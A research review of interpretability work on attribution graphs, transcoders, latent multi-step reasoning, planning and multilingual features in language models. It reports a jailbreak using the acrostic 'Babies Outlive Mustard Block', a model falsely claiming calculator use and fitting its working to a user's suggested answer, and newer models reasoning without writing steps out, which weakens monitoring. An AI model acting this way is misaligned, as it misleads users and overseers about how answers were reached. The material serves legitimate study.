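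The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features never became active. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs whose answer is "true", and write the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four respond when a pair matches and cancel contributions that would be wrong. A graph of this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, with no comparison of pairs in between. A per-layer transcoder, whose features cannot write to later layers, recovered both steps.

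The real network and the CLT can respond differently when an intermediate value is changed. In the example above, setting e to 0 in the real network gives i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the answer becomes "false". In the CLT the answer stays "true", because no active feature depends on e.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes, which grows more slowly than the number of vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has at most twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features have four times the penalty. Letting an early feature write the final answer therefore adds less to the penalty than using another feature at a later layer.

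The toy network may exaggerate the problem, because a lookup table can easily cover 16 inputs but can't cover ordinary language. The same researchers did find signs of the problem in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Given the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a common software licence, the model adds "sell". In the CLT graph, this looked like pure memorisation, with features in the first two layers leading almost directly to the answer. The per-layer graph also contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on a licence the researchers had made up, and suppressing them on the real one changed "sell" to "selling". The disagreement between the graphs doesn't by itself show which is wrong, but the effect of suppressing the verb features supports the more general mechanism.

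Per-layer transcoders can also show memorisation that the original network doesn't do. Olah used a network that gives the absolute value of each number x in its input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two terms for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a special feature for that input, because training penalises one active feature less than three. The original network processes that input like any other. Olah largely removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, which records how each output responds to a small change in each input number. Olah presents these results as preliminary, and they come only from toy networks.

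All three errors make a general procedure look like memorised cases or direct jumps. If they are typical, a CLT graph that seems to show memorisation is weak evidence that the model memorises, and a graph with several general steps is more credible because the training penalty works against finding them. Supernodes can cause the opposite error, since researchers may merge features that the model uses separately.

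### Checks on other models

One way to test the method is to apply it to a mechanism that researchers already understand. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT on the same model, with 59% token accuracy, and traced that sentence in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

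The CLT found features that promote larger numbers, without the laborious experiments behind the original discovery, but the circuit was less clean. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another feature contributes to the answer only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like a stored case than a comparison. A feature ranked 14th of 137 promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire selected these features using a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might isolate a cleaner circuit.

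*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model whose true features the researchers knew. The vectors that transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. This supports using transcoders for tracing, but 0.709 is still well short of a match.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report a less favourable result in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a small linear correction to the output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models with transcoders, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders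 on every measure, but they had not used such a correction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these features account for around half or more of all feature activity. They also respond to small changes in the input much as the original MLP does, while the other features mostly do not. When the researchers retrained transcoders with 32,000 features from a different random start, about 9,800 features had a close match in the new run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match in the new run. A feature that disappears when training is repeated is doubtful evidence of what the original model computes, even if its label makes sense. These results concern open models, and it is unclear how far they apply to the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

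### Which prompts the published graphs come from

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their case studies all come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

The failures are systematic. Some occur when the important computation happens in attention, as in the multiple-choice question about the Second World War. Unusual text causes a different failure. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

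This selection barely weakens the case studies as evidence that such mechanisms exist. It matters much more for the broader claim about general abstractions, because that claim suggests something about how the model usually works. On the other three-quarters of prompts, the model might use equally general mechanisms that the tools cannot capture, or it might use a mix of special cases. Researchers probably also recognise clean, general mechanisms in a graph more easily than messy ones, which would make the general ones overrepresented among the successes.

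### Can several circuits fit the same behaviour?

Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the Boolean network, the two-step circuit and the CLT's lookup table agree on every possible input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this undermines judging a CLT by its outputs. Two mechanisms that always give the same output in tests get the same score, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original model.

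This is a strong objection to relying on top-token agreement. It is weaker against the training method, because a CLT must also match the original's MLP outputs at every layer. Olah points out that matching a model step by step limits how much the mechanism can differ. If two sorting algorithms have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. But the Boolean CLT matched both layers and still used a different mechanism, so matching every layer is not enough either. Interventions can distinguish such cases because they measure effects in the original model, but only if researchers change the right intermediate value, and a graph that omits that value gives them no reason to try.

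A better score doesn't always identify the circuit that better matches the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers instead of transcoder features. Researchers usually score such a circuit by replacing the signals from everything outside it and checking how closely the output matches the original model's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automatic methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts.

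Part of the reason is that replacing signals puts the circuit in artificial conditions, and it can score well because it suits them. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of wrong ranking, 96 rankings reversed. Attribution graphs use different scores, so the percentages do not apply to them. But strong interventions on features also put the model in conditions that rarely occur otherwise.

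The proof by Sutter and colleagues implies that even a test based on interventions is weak evidence unless the translation between network and algorithm is simple. Attribution graphs meet this condition fairly well. Each feature reads and writes along fixed directions, and researchers train the transcoder before they have a hypothesis about a prompt, so they cannot shape it to fit the algorithm they expect to find. But they choose supernodes by hand for each prompt, which gives them back some freedom to fit the graph to that algorithm. In a stricter test, researchers would keep the same supernodes on new prompts and predict the effects of interventions before running them.

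## Does the model work through unspoken steps and plan ahead?

When a language model answers without first writing out its reasoning (known as chain-of-thought), any intermediate steps have to happen inside it, during the single pass through its layers that produces the next token. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" internally, and that it often has candidates for the last word of a line of poetry before it starts writing the line. Selected case studies can't support "routinely", but some of the individual cases are strong.

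### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. But its training data probably includes many texts that mention both cities, so it might also go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

The attribution graph shows both routes. On the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". The shortcut runs from the Dallas features to "say Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

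Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore handles the place and the kind of answer separately.

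This doesn't yet show that the answer depends on Texas, because suppressing Dallas also blocks the shortcut. Swapping the state features gives better evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", and the model is very unlikely to have memorised a link between Dallas and Sacramento, so some later step must take the state it receives and supply that state's capital.

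The researchers made similar swaps with other places, and those that are not US states needed stronger injections to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. A fully general "capital of" procedure would treat a country much like a state, so this one may be partly specialised for states. The word "state" in the prompt may also work against any other kind of place.

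We can't tell from the swap how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes, because the swap sends an artificially strong signal down one of them. The shortcut may also look more important in the graph than it is in the model, since cross-layer transcoders tend to learn direct jumps.

The swap meets the test of causal role. It also meets the test of recombination for one part of the computation, because the "capital of" step still worked after the researchers had replaced the state. It provides little evidence about invariance or reuse, because the Oakland prompt differs from the Dallas prompt by a single word. We don't learn whether the model would use the same Texas features for a differently worded question, or for one about the state's governor. The swap doesn't test extension either, because the capitals of US states are familiar material.

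### A diagnosis that the prompt does not mention

The unspoken step can also be a conclusion drawn from several clues. Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They then asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", and its other likely answer was "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

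Features for preeclampsia were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself, although the word isn't in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for rival diagnoses, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

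Besides showing a causal role, this case gives some evidence of invariance, because the same features respond to the name of a condition and to a description of a patient who has it. But the symptoms were textbook ones, and a similar prompt produced a much messier graph. In that prompt, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the breathlessness and swollen ankles, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promoted the answer but received only weak input from the symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

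### When the steps do not connect

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen note that Gemma 2 2B, an open model far smaller than Claude, has circuits for multi-step questions that look similar to Claude's Dallas circuit. Lindsey and colleagues write that earlier research found such reasoning "to varying degrees in different contexts", and their own paper includes a notable failure.

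A user tries to get around Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training by asking it to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make what they spell. The model writes "BOMB" and begins to comply before it breaks off and refuses. It doesn't refuse at once because it never combines the letters into an internal representation of a bomb. In the graph, each word leads separately to its own letter, and each letter contributes to the output on its own. About 10% of the time, the model produces something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH" instead.

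The failure continues after the model has written the word. Features for bombs are then active, but the features for making a bomb, which lead to a refusal, are not. When Lindsey and colleagues activated one of these bomb-making features on the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it reaches later in the reply, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the chance of a refusal to 6% at most. The model had both the subject and the request for instructions but did not combine them, whereas in the Dallas case it combined the state with the request for a capital.

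A model can also work out a result and fail to use it in time. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the open Qwen-3 family sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", because only one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". Choosing the right verb is a very small case of planning, because the model needs the number before it reaches the place where the number goes.

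### Planning the end of a line

A rhyming line has to make sense and end in a word with the right sound. A model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, choosing the last word in advance and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

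The researchers traced "rabbit" back through the graph and found important features on the line break, the token the model processes just before it writes the second line. Features on the final "it" of the first line activate features for words that rhyme with it. These activate features on the line break for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then contribute to "say rabbit" features just before the end of the second line.

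Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end its line with "habit". To test where the intervention has to take place, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break, which is hard to explain if the model doesn't look for a rhyme until the end of the line.

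The planned word also influences the words that come before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this transition to one that suits "habit". The researchers then let the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment, and found that the line's structure changed along with its ending.

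To test whether this works more widely, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended in the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Other lines led up to their ending less well, as in a poem where a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green."

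Neither of these lines rhymes, because the injection overrides the rhyme scheme. The 70% therefore measures how reliably the line break controls the end of the next line, not how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the cross-layer transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

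Planning does better on the five tests than the Dallas case. Its causal role is clear. The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" in many ordinary contexts, including misspellings, which is evidence of reuse. The model doesn't have a separate feature for planning to write the word. The injections show recombination, since the same planned word works in poems about different subjects. The evidence of invariance is thinner, but in one published example, injecting "rabbit" gave a line that ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal and not only the word. Nobody tried an unfamiliar word, so extension is again untested.

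### What separates planning from improvisation

A model doesn't necessarily plan its future words, even though they can often be predicted from its internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could probably predict many of its future tokens, but producing them requires no plan. They therefore set two causal conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

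Their example of possible forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Features for Austin may already be active at "Texas", and switching them off may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would very likely have written "is" even without knowing the capital.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure that is largely automatic. They use features from sparse autoencoders, each of which writes in a fixed direction W. A feature is planning for a later word y if it passes two checks:

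- *Future-token encoding*: when W is converted into a score for every token in the vocabulary, y is among the top K.
- *Precursor influence*: when the researchers subtract α·W from the residual stream at an earlier position (where α sets the strength) and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one other token before y changes, and y disappears from the output.

A case counts as improvisation if a feature promotes y but affects the output only immediately before y. The researchers leave a case undecided if y already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction produces nonsense.

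Nainani and colleagues' definition accepts any change in the intermediate words, even if the original words did nothing to prepare for y. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires the intermediate words to suit the planned ending, which is closer to what we normally mean by planning but harder to measure.

### Planning in open models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both checks at any point in the line. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word. A model can write a sensible line that rhymes correctly without planning it, so the couplets alone are not evidence of planning.

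The same model did plan in some programming tasks, according to these checks. The researchers used 60 short Python problems that the model solves correctly. When they suppressed features for a later token in the examples below, the code changed well before the point where that token would have appeared, and each changed program failed its tests.

| Task | Token the model was about to write | Later token already represented | Result of suppressing it |
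|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second element | The comma before the sorting rule | "1", the position to sort by | The model closes the bracket with no rule |
| Compute the n-th tetrahedral number | The first bracket of the formula | "2", from the factor (n+2) | The model starts a recursive calculation |
| Form the largest number from some digits | "digits" | "sort" | The program starts with "max_num =" and never sorts |

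The tetrahedral example also shows that the checks may be too permissive. The earliest feature for "2" is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. A transformer can't use later words in its prompt when it processes earlier ones, so if "find" comes before "tetrahedral number", as it would in the natural wording, this feature cannot be a plan for the formula.

Gemma switched between planning and improvisation across similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, handled the improvised cases correctly but did worse on those that involved planning. It did plan to some extent, so tuning seems to have improved the ability rather than created it.

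In the simplest kind of planning, a model chooses a word to fit the one after it. For example, it should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and raising them to five times their normal activity corrected many of the errors. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

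The planning features promote "an" largely through an intermediate step, a group of features that select the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features instead promote "an" directly, through a simple association between "an" and "accountant". They froze all the other features so that the planning features could act only directly, and the effects became much weaker.

On couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model usually began the second line with little planning, though it found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Halfway through the second line, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line, where it had features for the "-ayed" sound, and this information eventually made "laid"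 more likely.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The largest model then ended its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning of a sound. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under injection and from the original lines, then had the model complete each while still injecting the new rhyme. The model supplied the new rhyme about equally often in both sets. The injection had changed the earlier words but had not made them suit the new rhyme any better.

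Only a small minority of couplets contained features for one particular upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen injected such features into children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, and the larger models did so more often.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme word better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. This could be a sign of planning, but it could also mean that the line break merely collects information from the nearby rhyme word and that no later step uses it.

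To find out, Ma and Rui overwrote the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, doing this at layer 33 made 63% of the new lines end in the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, and to change the rhyme they had to overwrite the activity at the last word of the first line instead. They report that *What's the plan?* (2026) had found a similar result in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, using a different kind of intervention.

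In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the line break partway through the model. Overwriting the last word in the early layers changes the rhyme, but this stops working around layer 30, just as overwriting the line break starts to work. Five attention heads carry most of the information. When Ma and Rui replaced only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of lines ended in the other rhyme, which is 90% of the full effect of 63%. These estimates come from only five pairs of couplets, and the 95% confidence interval for the full effect runs from 48% to 78%.

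Gemma 3 27B uses the line break much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. A Llama model more than twice Gemma's size does not, so size alone can't explain the difference. But Ma and Rui measured only whether the line ended in the other rhyme. Their result shows that Gemma encodes the rhyme sound in advance, but doesn't show that it has selected a particular word or that it chooses the earlier words to fit one.

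Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore the best remaining example of a model planning a whole line backwards from its last word. But the evidence that the earlier words suit the ending comes mainly from one traced word ("like") and from reading sampled lines, which is less strict than the test on Qwen.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found another kind of backward reasoning when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, a calculation it could not do. Without help, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers note that the model might still have used statistical knowledge to guess, since their method could miss this.

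In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to make the final answer 4. (The true value, for an angle in radians, is about 0.76.) In the graph, the features behind 0.8 represent the suggested 4, the 5 the model was about to multiply by, and division by 5. The written calculation appears to lead to the user's answer, but the model had derived the intermediate value from that answer.

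Suppressing any of these groups of features moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the suggested answer, and each time the model wrote reasoning that arrived at the new one. For comparison, they used a problem the model can solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph for this problem showed the model using the square root of 64, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

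The suppression results meet the test of causal role. When the researchers varied the suggestion, the model applied the same division to different numbers, which looks like recombination. Because they changed the prompt and not the model's internal state, this doesn't show that the model used the same features each time. Whether the behavior counts as planning depends on the definition. The model chose an earlier number to fit a later one, as Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition requires. Under the rules of Nainani and colleagues, the case would be undecided because the target was already in the prompt.

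The graph also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, since this probably depends on attention. And the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. Detecting such reasoning would be much harder in an ordinary conversation, where nobody knows what to look for.

### Unspoken reasoning in newer models

These circuit studies examined models that are now well behind the best available. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview listed "opaque reasoning" among the capabilities relevant to the model's risks. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented two versions of a newer model with different safeguards. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), dated 3 December, says that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out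 its reasoning. It cites the model's system card and gives no figure of its own.

Lindsey also mentions an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This result concerns how much an observer can learn from the steps a model writes down, whereas the related finding about Mythos 5.2 is that it can do more without writing its steps down. Both make it riskier to rely on written reasoning to find out how a model reached its answer, as the cosine example did on a small scale.

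The improvement in Mythos 5.2 is a change in behaviour, but all five tests require evidence from inside the model. A model could solve more problems silently by forming longer chains of intermediate states like "Texas" or by learning more shortcuts like the one from Dallas to Austin, and the statement doesn't show which explains the improvement.

Hanna and Ameisen offer one reason to expect more planning in newer models. In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the actual words before it. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still sees the correct "an" when it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs and has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. They present this as a hypothesis, and their Qwen experiments did not test it.

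Researchers now have other ways to look for the missing steps. In October 2026, Anthropic reported preliminary results from an improved version of its Jacobian lens, a method that uses a model's activity to identify the words the model is disposed to say. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning.

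## Do different languages share the same concepts inside the model?

The Dallas prompt and the carrot couplet were both in English, so they can't show whether a state such as "Texas" or "rabbit" depends on the wording that led to it. Changing the language is a strict test of invariance, because "small", "petit" and "小" mean the same thing but share no letters or characters.

### One question in three languages

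Lindsey and colleagues found similar graphs when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each graph, separate features represent the operation (opposite), the operand (small) and the language. At the word for "small", early features represent its meaning as a size. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark. At that token, features in the middle layers represent the request for an antonym, and features in the first few layers track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text. The size and antonym features lead to multilingual features for largeness, and the language features help determine which word for "large" the model writes.

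The researchers then replaced each part in the original model and left the other two alone.

| Part | Features they replaced | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features, middle layers, last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Size features, early layers, on the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
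| Language | Language features, first few layers, last token | The features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Features from an English text led the model to the French opposite of "hot", which should not have happened if the model had a separate representation of heat for French. The synonym swap also weakened the features for largeness and left earlier parts of the circuit unchanged, as expected from the graph.

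The synonym swap worked only at an unnatural strength, when the synonym features reached about four times their activity in the English synonym prompt. The researchers set them to six times. But the threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features fit the French and Chinese computations about as well as the English one. Lindsey and colleagues compare the features to function vectors, which are directions that make a model apply a particular operation.

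This is the clearest case of recombination so far, although Lindsey and colleagues changed only one part at a time. Christensen and colleagues ran a harder test by supplying both the function and the programming language. "Small" and "hot" are also very common words, so the model may be using a stored table of opposites instead of a general rule. If so, the swaps suggest that it uses the same table for all three languages.

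### How much do the circuits overlap?

Of the 27 features in the graphs' multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning keeps the features that most influence the answer, so the model seems to represent the question similarly in each language but rely on partly different features to answer it. The pruning threshold may explain some of the difference, since a feature can fall just above it in one graph and just below it in another. Either way, a simplified diagram with a single box labelled "antonym" makes the three circuits look more alike than they are.

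The antonym features also seem to promote largeness by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so they miss this important link. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their own method. The evidence that the antonym operation matters therefore comes mainly from the synonym swap.

To find out how common shared features are, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded which features were active anywhere in each version, then calculated

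overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version.

Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features in some layer and its French translation activates 80, with 60 in common. Then 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 features are active in at least one of the two, and the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 80 features but shares only 20 with the English one, the overlap is 20/160 = 0.125. Lindsey and colleagues used unrelated paragraphs like this as a baseline, because some features are active in almost any text.

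In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much more widely shared across languages. The middle layers also shared more features across languages than those of a smaller model did. This makes sense if early layers combine tokens into words and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. In the French antonym prompt, for example, "contraire" spans several tokens, which the model has to combine before the multilingual features can respond to the word.

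The measure is fairly crude. It counts a feature as shared even if it is active at unrelated points in the two paragraphs. Translations also share names and numbers that unrelated paragraphs don't, so the baseline doesn't remove every surface similarity. Most names are written differently in Chinese, but digits often stay the same. The measure also records only that features are active, so it can't show that the model uses them.

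### Sharing in open models

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12-layer models they had trained themselves on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025). English made up between 20% and 90% of each model's training text. They trained the cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of each language so that the features would not favour the dominant one.

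Instead of comparing translations, they measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the five languages:

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l, counted in short passages of text. The result is scaled to range from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five.

Scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained only on the other four languages had the same pattern, so sharing doesn't require English as a common reference point. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern an architectural property. Their four-layer models didn't show it, which they take as a sign that a model needs a minimum size to develop it. But those models also learned from different texts, a set of translated short stories,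 so size may not be the whole explanation.

They also tried to change the output language. In the last layers, they found features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Switching these off and adding those of another language made the right word in the new language much more likely, but they usually had to make further changes before the model produced that word. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they found early features that indicate the language after a quotation mark, but they didn't consistently find these in other kinds of prompt. The language part of Claude's antonym circuit may therefore depend partly on how the question was written.

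The largest model trained for this study had only 178 million parameters, though an existing one-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern across its layers. Few other groups have checked such results with cross-layer transcoders. In 2026, Draye and colleagues named only two applications of the tool outside Anthropic, including this study.

Other methods find shared concepts too, including grammatical ones. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense from the middle layer of two eight-billion-parameter models. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. The overlap between languages for the same concept reached 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages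 that mark gender.

When the researchers removed every feature shared by at least two languages, the classifiers' performance for Llama 3 fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. Because the model may depend on different features than the classifiers do, the researchers also changed the features while the model was running. They could make it choose plural verbs in different languages by activating the same feature.

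The most direct test moves a concept from one language to another without using features. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) did this with word translations. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as it translated single nouns. Suppose the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its activity at that word with its average activity from other prompts, where it was translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", the French word for "mill", the average must carry the concept in a form the model can use to produce French.

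For most language pairs, this produced the intended word about as often as ordinary translation, or more often. Körner and colleagues checked the outputs by hand and found that some of the apparent improvements came from a change of meaning. The French "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and averaging over several languages shifted the model's output from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". The averages therefore don't necessarily make the model a better translator, but the shift suggests that they carry a meaning common to several languages.

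### Does the model "think in English"?

Features taken from English prompts would also work in French if the model first converted every prompt into English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for this conversion in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word scores as if it came from the final layer.

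When the model translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens gives "flower" in the middle layers and "花" only near the end. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language dominates in the first 40, English dominates in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese dominates in the last ten.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates into English, because the logit lens detects only the part of the residual stream that points towards output words, and before layer 70 the residual stream was mostly unrelated to those directions.

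Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) go further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four open models write sentences in other languages, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, the least multilingual of the four, and for 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual. The English equivalent generally appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the".

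Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the residual stream. Vectors derived from English sentences worked better than vectors derived from the language the model was writing. They argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well in a universal space.

Another possible explanation is that models have seen far more English, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of the same concept. Körner and colleagues also got a different result with EuroLLM. When it was writing Chinese or Russian, activity averaged across several other languages worked at least as well as activity from English prompts. EuroLLM was trained on a more varied mix of languages, so both results could be correct for the models tested.

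Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses multilingual concepts but defaults to English for output. Its multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

A shared feature that favors English words could produce the logit-lens results without any translation into English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared feature adds 3 to the score of "large" and 1 to the score of "grand", and that later French features add 4 to "grand". The logit lens ranks "large" first until the French features act, even if the shared feature responds equally to both languages.

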